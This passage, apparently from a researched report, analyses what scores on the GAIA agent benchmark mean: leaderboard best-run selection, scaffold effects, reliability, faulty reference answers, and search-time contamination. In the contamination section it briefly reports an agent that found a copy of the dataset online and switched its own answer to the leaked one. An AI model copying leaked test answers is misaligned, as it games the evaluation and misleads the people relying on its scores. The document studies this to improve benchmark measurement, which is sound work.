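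GAIA is closer to FRAMES in this respect, but *ToolOrchestra* does not report a GAIA result, and NVIDIA's project page lists web interaction among the areas it had not evaluated. The 90.37 percent comes from the leaderboard, and no published comparison shows how the same tools and models would do under an untrained orchestrator. Saying that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 90 percent on GAIA would be misleading, since the models it could call seem to have included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

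### Combining two kinds of agent

ToolOrchestra gives each step to a suitable model. JD.com's JoyAgent instead has complete agents answer the same question in different ways and then combines their answers.

A plan-first agent writes a plan, carries out the steps and revises the plan from time to time. A step-by-step agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. According to *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, planning gives steadier results on tasks that divide cleanly into parts, while working step by step suits tasks that need exploration, though its results vary more from run to run.

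The full design takes a vote among three or five agents, such as two step-by-step agents and one plan-first agent. The simpler version in JD.com's comparison has one step-by-step agent and one plan-first team, made up of a planner, a web researcher and an agent for logic and code. Two answers can't produce a majority, so a separate critic model compares parts of both work records and gives the final answer.

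| Validation score (%) | All questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step agent | 71.5 | 84.9 | 75.6 | 30.8 |
| Plan-first team | 70.3 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 34.6 |
| Both, with a critic | 75.2 | 86.6 | 77.9 | 42.3 |

The combination beat the better of its two agents by 3.7 points, or about six questions. It did better at every level, which suggests that the two agents make somewhat different mistakes and that the critic often picks the right answer. The drawback is that it has to run both agents on every question, plus the critic.

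Adding agents did not always help. When JD.com added one that operated a web browser, the score of its plan-first team of agents fell to between 53 and 59 percent, depending on how the team was organized.

The critic also left room for improvement. JoyAgent found the correct answer in at least one of three attempts on 82.4 percent of questions (its pass@3 score), so always choosing that answer would have gained it about 12 more questions.

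JoyAgent scored 67.1 percent on the test set in October 2025, far below the later leaders. It used Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini, while many systems above 90 percent used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so combining answers can't fully explain the rise.

### Best runs, many versions and three attempts

Hugging Face lists only each entry's best run, which favors lucky runs. Suppose a system's score has a standard deviation of one point from run to run. The best of three runs would be about 0.8 points above the system's true average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points, or nearly five questions.

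Submitting many versions has the same effect. The 18 official entries on Steel's list come from only nine named systems. JoinAI has four versions, with 261, 268, 271 and 273 correct answers. The first gain, of seven questions, may well reflect better models. The next two, of three and two questions, are small enough to be luck. Microsoft's HALO has two versions whose scores differ by one question.

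CustomGPT.ai probably built many versions too. Its June entry appears as "v22" in the July copy of the leaderboard, but as "v44" in the company's *GAIA Benchmark: What It Measures for Enterprise AI*, which still presented the result as the top score in November 2026. It is unclear from these labels how many versions the company ran on the test questions.

Repeated submissions also weaken the protection that secret answers provide. Each submission returns a score, so a team can keep the changes that raise it, including some that help only on these 301 questions. Trase made fixes between submissions, and resubmitting gave it another try at the same questions. Red Cell Partners presents those fixes as ordinary product improvement, and many of them probably were.

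Developers can choose a flattering measure as well as a flattering run. Alita, an agent that starts with few tools and builds others as it needs them, is known for a score of 87.27 percent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note in their comparison that this is a pass@3 score on the validation set, which counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is correct. Alita's single-attempt score was 75.15 percent, or 20 fewer questions. In their table, 87.27 percent puts Alita level with the best outside system on the validation set, while 75.15 percent would put it fifth.

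*Agent KB* lists all three scores for another Alita configuration, which used Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o:

| Attempts allowed | Score (%) | Questions solved out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.73 | 120 |
| 2 | 78.79 | 130 |
| 3 | 86.06 | 142 |

If Alita had a 72.73 percent chance of solving each question, it would solve about 98 percent of them within three independent attempts (1 − 0.2727³). It solved 86 percent, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain questions, where extra attempts help much less than they do with occasional slips.

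### The size of a three-question lead

Even a single run, chosen in advance, would be an imprecise measure because 301 questions are only a sample of the questions a user might ask. The usual estimate of the sampling error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 92 percent, this is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 301) = 0.0156, or about 1.6 points. A 95 percent margin of error is roughly twice that, or three points either way. CustomGPT.ai's 93.36 percent is therefore compatible with anything from about 90.5 to 96 percent on similar questions, before any allowance for choosing the best run.

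Each question is worth a third of a point, so CustomGPT.ai's one-point lead over the two systems tied at 92.36 percent comes from three questions. Because all the systems answered the same questions, comparisons between them are more precise than the margin of error suggests. Only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong help show which is better.

A three-question lead is still too small to be statistically convincing, whatever the pattern of answers. The evidence for CustomGPT.ai would be strongest if it and a rival differed on only three questions and CustomGPT.ai got all three right. But two equally good systems that differed on three questions would split them 3 to 0, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. If they differed on more questions, say 13 with a split of 8 to 5, the evidence would be weaker.

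CustomGPT.ai's nine-question lead over NVIDIA is harder to judge because the leaderboard does not publish answers question by question, so outsiders can't tell how many misses the two systems share. If NVIDIA missed the same 20 questions as CustomGPT.ai and nine more, chance would produce such a one-sided result 0.4 percent of the time. If they shared ten misses, NVIDIA would have missed 19 questions that CustomGPT.ai got right, and CustomGPT.ai would have missed 10 that NVIDIA got right. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14 percent of the time.

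The rise since 2024 is far too large for any of these effects to explain. H2O.ai's first winning entry got 196 questions right, 85 fewer than CustomGPT.ai's entry.

### Passing the human score

CustomGPT.ai's score is also higher than the 92 percent that Mialon and colleagues reported for people. The scores by level show how small the difference is:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
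|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.7 |
| CustomGPT.ai (%) | 97.85 | 91.82 | 89.80 | 93.36 |

A person who matched the human success rate at each level would get about 276 of the 301 test questions right, five fewer than CustomGPT.ai. Four of those five are at Level 1. The two scores are equal at Level 2, which has more than half of the questions. The difference is within the sampling error, and the human rates come from a different set of questions.

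People and systems also earned their scores under different rules. Each person worked alone and gave one answer, while the leading systems can consult several models, check their work repeatedly and submit their best run. People would do better under those rules too. At least one of the two checkers was right on every valid question, so a pair who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would have scored 100 percent.

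The systems can also be slower than people. The one that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built took about 23 minutes and 49 model calls per question, while people averaged 7 to 18 minutes, depending on the difficulty level.

A small team without its own model can now build a system that answers GAIA's questions about as accurately as one careful, educated person. The best system of 2023 failed on 85 percent of them. CustomGPT.ai cautions that its result is not artificial general intelligence and does not show that its agent is better than people at other work.

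## How much of the score comes from the software around the model

CustomGPT.ai reached first place without training a model, so its scaffold, the software around the model, must have contributed to the score. The official leaderboard doesn't show how much, because entrants choose their models and scaffolds together and often change both between submissions. Measuring the scaffold's share requires changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. A team led from Princeton University and an independent researcher, Jason Starace, have each done this on GAIA's public validation questions. In both studies, the largest difference between scaffolds running the same model was about 28 points.

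### The same models in two scaffolds

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) ran ten models from 2025 or shortly before, some at two reasoning settings, for a total of 23 runs on all 165 validation questions. One of its two scaffolds was Open Deep Research, Hugging Face's copy of OpenAI's system. The other was HAL's own Generalist Agent, which HAL also uses on coding and customer service tests. The Generalist Agent has Google search, a web page reader, Python, a command line, file tools and a separate model for looking at images. It revises its plan every four steps and stops after 200. Both scaffolds build on Hugging Face's smolagents library.

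Nine model settings ran in both scaffolds:

| Model and reasoning setting | Generalist Agent (%) | Open Deep Research (%) | Generalist's lead in questions | Cost, Generalist | Cost, Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2 | 35.8 | +47 | $122 | $114 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4 | 37.0 | +32 | $131 | $415 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7 | 19.4 | +22 | $8 | $19 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2 | 47.9 | +17 | $73 | $81 |
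| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4 | 28.5 | +13 | $29 | $77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3 | 24.8 | +9 | $73 | $143 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 | −1 | $74 | $110 |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5 | 55.8 | −2 | $59 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3 | 57.6 | −45 | $273 | $1,686 |

On average the Generalist Agent scored about six points higher than Open Deep Research, but the difference varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 got 82 questions right in the Generalist Agent and 83 in Open Deep Research, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning got 106 and 59. Someone who tested the two models in only one scaffold would therefore find Claude ahead by 24 questions or behind by 24, depending on which scaffold they chose.

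The team ran each combination only once, since repeating the expensive ones would have cost thousands of dollars. A difference of ten questions between two single runs can easily be luck. A few unlucky answers can't explain a difference of 45, but something going wrong during one of the runs could.

This probably happened to Claude Opus 4 in the Generalist Agent, where it scored 30.3 percent without high reasoning and 64.8 percent with it. Extra reasoning seldom makes that much difference. Across HAL's nine benchmarks, raising the reasoning setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The low-scoring run also cost less than half as much as the other and did about equally badly on easy and hard questions, which fits an agent that often stopped early for reasons unrelated to the question.

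The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper describes several ways the scaffold, the software around the model, can affect a score. For example, a model provider may reject requests that arrive too quickly, and if the scaffold doesn't retry or report the error, the grader records a wrong answer. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds relied on, so developers had to rewrite those scaffolds.

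Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poor results in Open Deep Research suggest a bad match between model and scaffold more than a crash. Without extra reasoning, the model cost three times as much to run there as in the Generalist Agent and got 32 fewer questions right, so it seems to have kept working without making progress. Checking the logs could settle this, but the team's automated log analysis didn't cover GAIA. In three of the benchmarks it did cover, agents hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks.

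In Open Deep Research, o3 also scored only 32.7 percent, far below the smaller o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 28.5 percent, half of its predecessor's score. Neither ran in the Generalist Agent, so there is no second score for comparison. GPT-5 didn't run there either. Its 62.8 percent was the best score in Open Deep Research by five points, but it might have been higher in the Generalist Agent.

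### What a run costs

The 23 runs cost about $7,600 in total, and the five with a Claude Opus model account for 71 percent of that. Dividing each run's cost by its number of correct answers gives a fairer comparison:

| Model and reasoning setting | Scaffold | Score (%) | Cost of the run | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Generalist Agent | 32.7 | $7.80 | $0.14 |
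| o4-mini, high | Generalist Agent | 54.5 | $59.39 | $0.66 |
| o4-mini, low | Generalist Agent | 58.2 | $73.26 | $0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | Generalist Agent | 64.2 | $122.49 | $1.16 |
| GPT-5, medium | Open Deep Research | 62.8 | $359.83 | $3.49 |
| Claude Opus 4, high | Generalist Agent | 64.8 | $665.89 | $6.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Open Deep Research | 57.6 | $1,686.07 | $17.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | Open Deep Research | 25.4 | $1,473.64 | $35.09 |

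More expensive runs got more questions right, up to the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spending more than that brought almost no improvement. Claude Opus 4 with high reasoning cost $543 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got one more question right. The three most expensive runs, all with Opus models in Open Deep Research, scored 57.6, 25.4 and 28.5 percent.

The scaffold affected cost as well as score. The Generalist Agent was cheaper for eight of the nine settings that ran in both scaffolds, and the most accurate run at every budget used it.

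Princeton University's online leaderboard lists an even cheaper run, DeepSeek V3 in the Generalist Agent, at $4.97. The paper gives $29.27 for the same score. Both DeepSeek V3 runs cost just over a sixth as much online as in the paper, and both DeepSeek R1 runs about a thirteenth, while the other models' costs match. The website probably applies lower token prices to the same runs. At those prices, runs cost from 3 cents to about $10 per question. These figures exclude the cost of engineers to build the scaffold, which was the larger expense for CustomGPT.ai.

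### Three scaffolds and five newer models

HAL's comparison uses single runs of older models and includes some apparent breakdowns. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test with five newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and GPT-5.5. Starace published predictions and an analysis plan before collecting data, gave each agent three attempts per question, and used GAIA's official grading program. The test covered the 139 validation questions at Levels 1 and 2.

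Each model ran in three scaffolds:

- ReAct is the ordinary agent loop, here in the default GAIA setup from Inspect Evals.
- Planner-Actor-Rater splits the work into three roles. A planner divides up the task, an actor carries out each part with tools, and a rater reviews the progress and either asks for changes or ends the task.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without any tools. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out.

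In each run, the same model played every role. Starace turned extended reasoning off for all five models, mainly to control costs, so their scores probably understate what they can do.

The main measure is the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
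| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

A gap of this kind can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce a small one even among three identical scaffolds. GPT-5.5's gaps therefore show almost no effect from the scaffold, but the gaps of more than 20 points are too large to be random variation.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. But at Level 2, Opus had the largest gap, scoring 84 percent in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56 percent in ReAct. So it isn't safe to assume that better models will make scaffolds irrelevant, although Noam Brown's warning to scaffold builders might suggest they will, and GPT-5.5 is some evidence for his view.

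The table's 28-point gap for Opus at Level 2 leaves out attempts that ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code the testing software couldn't read. This mostly happened with the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. The errors came from fetching web pages, so the excluded attempts may have involved harder searches than the rest, and leaving them out could inflate the planning scaffolds' scores. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

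The other is that the scaffolds used different tools. ReAct kept the default web browser, which the model operates one action at a time, while the two planning scaffolds used a search tool that usually ran on the model provider's own search service. Opus improved by similar amounts in both planning scaffolds, so better search may explain much of its gain. Since tools are part of the scaffold, the result still shows that the scaffold matters, but it is weak evidence for the importance of planners and raters.

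The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is a cleaner test of structure. At Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6 percent when it wrote the whole plan in advance, well below its scores with the other two scaffolds. A weak model may get stuck with a bad plan if it makes one before seeing any search results.

Starace also expected planning to help with questions that involve documents, but it didn't. Only 16 questions had a suitable attachment, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with plain ReAct.

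ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with about nine for Planner-Actor-Rater and six for Planner-then-executor. The difference in browsers may also explain some of this gap, since each click counts as a call. When a tool call failed, ReAct agents still answered correctly 38 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for Planner-Actor-Rater.

Gemini in Planner-then-executor had the best combination of accuracy and cost. It scored 84.3 percent at Level 1 for $0.14 per correct answer and 86.0 percent at Level 2 for $0.23. Running all 139 questions once would cost about $23. The best HAL run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released a year earlier, cost $122 for all 165 questions and got about 65 percent of these 139 right. Starace calculated costs from logged token counts, which may miss some charges for search, but the price of a good GAIA score has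 clearly dropped.

About 6 percent of the planned attempts never finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. The test also left out Level 3, where planning might help more because the questions take many steps.

### Asking the same question five times

HAL's GAIA leaderboard mostly lists models from 2025. Newer results come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who ran 15 models in the Generalist Agent, five times each, on all 165 validation questions:

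- OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (with and without reasoning) and GPT-5.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

On GAIA, average accuracy ranged from 12.9 to 79.2 percent, according to Princeton HAL's results table.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how far users could depend on these agents. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is based on how often an agent gets the same result on the same question. If p is the share of runs in which the agent answers a question correctly, then

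consistency on that question = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a question if it is right in all five runs or wrong in all five. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The overall score is the average across all questions.

The most accurate agent had a consistency score of 0.84, which implies that it was right in some runs and wrong in others on 28 to 41 of the 165 questions. The range depends on how its five runs split on those questions. A four-to-one split lowers a question's score by 0.64, so if all the mixed results were four-to-one, it would take mixed results on 25 percent of the questions to lower the overall score by 0.16. If they were all three-to-two, it would take 17 percent.

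The same score also determines how often two runs disagree. Five runs make ten pairs, of which four disagree in a four-to-one split and six in a three-to-two split. Whatever the mix of splits, a consistency score of 0.84 means that two runs of the same agent disagreed on 10 percent of the questions, on average. For the least consistent agents, at 0.58, it was 26 percent.

A high consistency score isn't always good news. The agent with 12.9 percent accuracy also scored 0.84, because it was reliably wrong.

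The disagreements are surprising because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their default settings. Even at zero, small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change a word, and one different word in a search query can lead to different pages. Live search results also change between runs.

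The average of 79.2 percent is too optimistic for someone who needs the right answer every time. The top agent was right in all five runs on only 59 to 74 percent of the questions, depending on how the mixed results split.

Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as hurried users might type them, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. The top agent kept 88 percent of its original accuracy, which would mean a score of around 70 percent. Some of that loss may come from GAIA's strict answer format, since a casual rewrite can make the formatting instructions less clear. Simulated tool failures barely affected the best agents.

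An earlier version of the study had a mistake in its consistency formula that scored every question with mixed results as zero, so consistency figures from before the correction are too low.

The website *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also reports two problems with the Generalist Agent. Agents had been able to reach GAIA's answers, and a missing software component had made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, the most common type of attachment. The researchers fixed both problems for the final version. The 2025 HAL runs used an earlier version of the same scaffold, so some of the Generalist Agent's lead over Open Deep Research may have come from leaked answers, though the Excel fault would have lowered its score.

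### Knowing when an answer is wrong

An agent that is wrong a fifth of the time can still be useful if it warns the user when it is unsure. To test this, the researchers had each agent review its work on a question and rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

Calibration measures how closely these ratings match the agent's success rate. The researchers group answers with similar ratings and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1. If an agent gives ten answers with 90 percent confidence and seven are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. An agent with that gap in every group would score 0.80.

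The most accurate agent had a calibration score of 0.79, which means its confidence was off by 21 points on average. It was also wrong 21 percent of the time. An agent with that error rate would get the same calibration score if it claimed 100 percent confidence in every answer, so this agent was probably close to certain nearly all the time, though its ratings may have varied a little.

A second measure, discrimination, supports this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The most accurate agent scored 0.57. Another agent was right 68.5 percent of the time but scored 0.97 for calibration and 0.80 for discrimination. If a person can check the doubtful answers, this agent may well be the better choice, although it makes about 18 more mistakes on 165 questions than the most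 accurate one.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA had not noticeably improved and had worsened in some of the newest. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. These results come from one scaffold, and a scaffold that checks its own answers might do better.

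### Why 79 percent and 93 percent are both right

The best average in the reliability study is 14 points below CustomGPT.ai's 93.36 percent. The study uses the validation questions, which usually produce higher scores than the hidden test questions, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the difference.

The software around the model, called the scaffold, probably explains much of the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the 15 models in the study, so it scored at most 79.2 percent with the Generalist Agent scaffold. The system that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built on the same model scored 89.70 percent on the same 165 questions, even without its self-editing. Some of this difference of at least 17 questions may be luck, and the two teams may have blocked different sources of leaked answers.

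The time allowed for each task also affects the score. The reliability study stopped each task after 10 minutes, less than half the time that system took on average. The Princeton researchers also averaged five runs of a single model, whereas many leaderboard entries rely on mixed models, best-run scores or repeated submissions.

The leaderboard shows what is possible with plenty of engineering. For a single model in a simple, general-purpose agent, 79 percent is a more realistic estimate of the best a company can expect on questions like GAIA's. Neither number is enough for choosing between models, because HAL's two scaffolds ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 in opposite orders. The company would need to test each model several times in the scaffold it intends to use. If nobody will check the answers, the most relevant figure is the share of questions that an agent gets right every time,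 which was at most 74 percent for the best agent in the study.

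## Faulty questions and leaked answers

Every GAIA score, including those in Princeton's reliability study, depends on the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong or out of date, an agent that does everything right gets no credit. An agent can also get full credit by finding the reference answer online and copying it. Both problems affect the 165 validation questions.

### The GAIA-Verified audit

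In July 2026, a user named anivenu on Hugging Face and anirudhvenu on GitHub audited the validation set and judged 27 of the 165 questions, or 16.4 percent, defective. The resulting dataset, *GAIA-Verified*, drops 18 questions that the auditor could not fix and corrects the reference answers of the other nine, leaving 147 questions. Neither Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, nor GAIA's creators produced it.

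The auditor did not reword any questions or change the grading program. The defects are of four kinds:

- The source has changed. The answer was right when the annotator recorded it, but since then a database has recalculated its figures, or a website has deleted the page or dropped a feature.
- The wording leads to a different answer if the assistant reads the question literally.
- The annotator made a mistake that anyone could have proved at the time.
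- The reference answer breaks GAIA's own format rules. The standard prompt tells assistants to leave out articles, but two reference answers include one. If the reference were "the lighthouse", the grading program would compare "thelighthouse" with "lighthouse" and mark an obedient assistant wrong.

Changed sources and unclear wording account for most of the 27, and plain annotator errors are a minority.

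One question, reprinted in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), shows how much depends on the wording, whether or not the audit counts it as defective. It asks how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace, using the closest distance given on Wikipedia. The question doesn't give a date for the Wikipedia page or say which of Kipchoge's times to use, though he set the official world record twice and ran faster in an unofficial event. These ambiguities don't change the answer, because the question asks for rounding to the nearest 1,000 hours and all three times give the same result.

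The units are less clear. "How many thousand hours" calls for an answer in thousands, but the instruction to leave out comma separators suggests the full number of hours. An assistant could reasonably give either, but the grading program accepts only one.

A content filter can also stop some models from answering a sound question, and an audit that only compares questions with their answers would miss this. Starace found that a filter repeatedly blocked Anthropic's models on a question about the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson song, probably because the question involves copyrighted lyrics. The filter interrupted 21 attempts at this question and one other, and 15 of those attempts never recovered. No other company's models had this problem.

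### How well others have confirmed the audit

Nobody seems to have independently reviewed the whole audit, but user reports give some support to parts of it. On the original dataset's Hugging Face discussion page, four users had each reported a wrong or doubtful answer to a specific question, and a fifth had reported several. These reports make it likely that some reference answers are wrong, but they don't establish a total of 27.

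*OWL* (2025), a paper about a multi-agent system, gives a lower number, attributing 9.62 percent of the system's failures on GAIA to unclear language or ambiguous questions. The percentages for all its error categories fit a total of 52 failures, so this was five questions. But the analysis has no category for wrong reference answers, and more web pages have changed since then.

OpenAI used many more reviewers when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, it selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). Those 82 are 16.4 percent of the full 500, which happens to be the same share as in GAIA-Verified.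 The true share is probably higher, because the audit left out the other 362 problems.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws in 25.7 percent of all tasks and 20.6 percent of those that test agents or tool use. When experts reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73 percent and at least partly agreed with 91 percent.

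A defect rate of 16.4 percent is therefore plausible for GAIA, but it is one person's judgment. If GAIA-Verified were only as precise as the automated audit, about 20 of its 27 findings would be fully correct, and the defect rate for the validation set would be about 12 percent.

### The highest score an honest agent can get

An agent that misses all 27 defective questions and gets everything else right scores 138/165, or 83.6 percent. It can score higher if it happens to read an ambiguous question as the annotator did, or finds an archived copy of a page that has changed. If it misses only the nine questions with wrong reference answers, it scores 156/165, or 94.5 percent. A perfect agent that never sees the answers should score between these two figures.

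OpenAI and Manus announced validation scores of about 67 and 73 percent in early 2025. These are well below both ceilings, so the defects are no reason to doubt them. If anything, the defects make such agents look worse than they are. The best agent in Princeton's reliability study averaged 79.2 percent, or about 131 correct answers. If it missed every defective question, it got 131 of the 138 sound ones right, or 95 percent. An agent should be less likely to match the answer key on defective questions than on sound ones, so its accuracy on the sound ones was probably between 79 and 95 percent.

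Errors in the answer key can also make an agent look overconfident, since a correct answer given with high confidence may be marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues saw this on τ-bench, a customer service test. When they left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence ratings matched their results better. On GAIA they used all 165 questions, so some of the overconfidence they measured there may come from errors in the answer key.

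Scores above 83.6 percent need more explanation because only 138 of the 165 validation questions are sound. The self-editing system that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had 154 answers marked correct, or 93.33 percent, so it must have matched the reference answer on at least 16 of the 27 defective questions. With self-editing turned off, it had 148 marked correct and must have matched at least ten.

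The audit may be too strict, or the system may have been good at guessing what the annotators meant. The system may also have found leaked answers, or its developers may have tuned it on the public questions. But it scored 89.04 percent on the hidden test questions, so leaks and tuning can't account for most of its performance.

The nine corrected questions could help separate these explanations. An agent that gives the old, wrong answer has either made the same mistake as the annotator or copied the answer. Repeating several unrelated mistakes would be strong evidence of copying. *GAIA-Verified* lists the old answers next to the new ones, so anyone with a record of an agent's validation answers could run this test. It would work best on questions where the annotator made an error, since an agent could find an outdated answer on an archived web page without copying it from the benchmark.

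### Defects in the hidden test set

No published audit gives a defect rate for the test set. Its questions came from the same process as the validation set's and rely on the same changing web, so they probably have similar faults. The test answers are kept secret to prevent copying, but outsiders therefore can't check them, which makes errors harder to find.

CustomGPT.ai's leaderboard entry matched the reference answer on 281 of the 301 test questions, so unless it had access to leaked answers, at most 20 questions (6.6 percent) can have reference answers that are impossible to match. In the validation set, nine of 165 reference answers (5.5 percent) were wrong. At that rate, about 16 test answers would be wrong, and a perfect agent would beat CustomGPT.ai by only about four questions.

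### The Bing leak and the closed leaderboard

In 2024, developers using the validation questions to track their progress found that Bing had indexed GAIA's dataset page on Hugging Face. One validation question is about a University of Leicester paper on whether a character named Hiccup could catch enough fish to feed a dragon. A Bing search for the paper's title returned a snippet containing both the question and its answer.

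An agent could benefit from a leaked answer without looking for it, because the obvious first step is to search for the paper, and the answer would have appeared in the search results before the agent opened any page. The developers expected to have to exclude some questions from their own tests. Hugging Face responded by restricting access to the dataset, which should keep crawlers out.

The restriction can't remove copies elsewhere, and the questions keep spreading. Hugging Face's public course on agents uses 20 validation questions for its final exercise, according to *What is GAIA?*, a participant's notes. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* lists 27 Level 1 questions, presumably from the 53 with public answers, since the researchers needed answers to grade against. Starace's paper reprints two questions with their identification numbers. A question without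 its answer does less harm, but finding one still reveals to an agent that it is taking a test. The identification number also makes the answer easier to look up.

Questions can also enter training data through a product's records of user messages. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, the paper about the business agent Leni, describes a search of 30,104 user messages that the company drew training signals from. Four messages contained benchmark questions, including two from GAIA's validation set. Staff had typed them while testing the product in March 2026. Two questions hardly matter, but a popular chatbot that many outside developers have tested on GAIA could have collected far more.

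The validation leaderboard was still open in early 2025. Hugging Face later closed it as "no longer informative", which is a fair description because the set contains both faulty and leaked answers.

### How often agents find the answers

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds a test question or its answer on the web during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured it in three agents from the AI search company Perplexity, using Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of it on Hugging Face.

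| Contaminated questions (%) | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and switched to it. To test whether the copies were raising scores, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. The effect on the overall score is small, since 15 percent of Sonar Pro's 84 contaminated HLE questions is about 13 questions out of 2,500, or half a percentage point.

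Answers may also leak from sites other than Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. Some newer pages may have repeated the questions, although others may just have contained useful information. The leak also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

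Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open search model, on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three kinds of leak:

- A search returns addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that host test questions.
- A page contains the question or its original context, but not the answer.
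- A page contains both the question and the answer.

They detected the first kind by matching web addresses, the second by measuring how much text a page shared with the question, and the third by using another AI model as a judge. On a human-labeled sample, the judge detected 83.3 percent of the leaked answers with no false positives.

The paper's main finding is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent. This figure seems to come from 149 HLE questions in biology and chemistry. The agent scored 24.8 percent on all of them and 20.8 percent on those where no search returned a suspicious address, but that smaller set may be harder. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent scored higher on the questions without suspicious addresses (92.8 percent) than overall (91.3 percent). The agent also found the actual answer to only three of the 149 HLE questions, which can't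 have added more than two points to its score.

The results for MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, are more convincing. The agent retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24 percent, and got more than 95 percent of those right. In a separate check, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

Neither study measured GAIA, and their rates differ too much to apply to it. On the validation set, 3 percent would be about five questions and 24 percent about 40. GAIA's annotators wrote new questions, so fewer copies of them should exist than of old medical exams. But agents often make dozens of searches for one GAIA question, and each search gives them another chance to find a copy.

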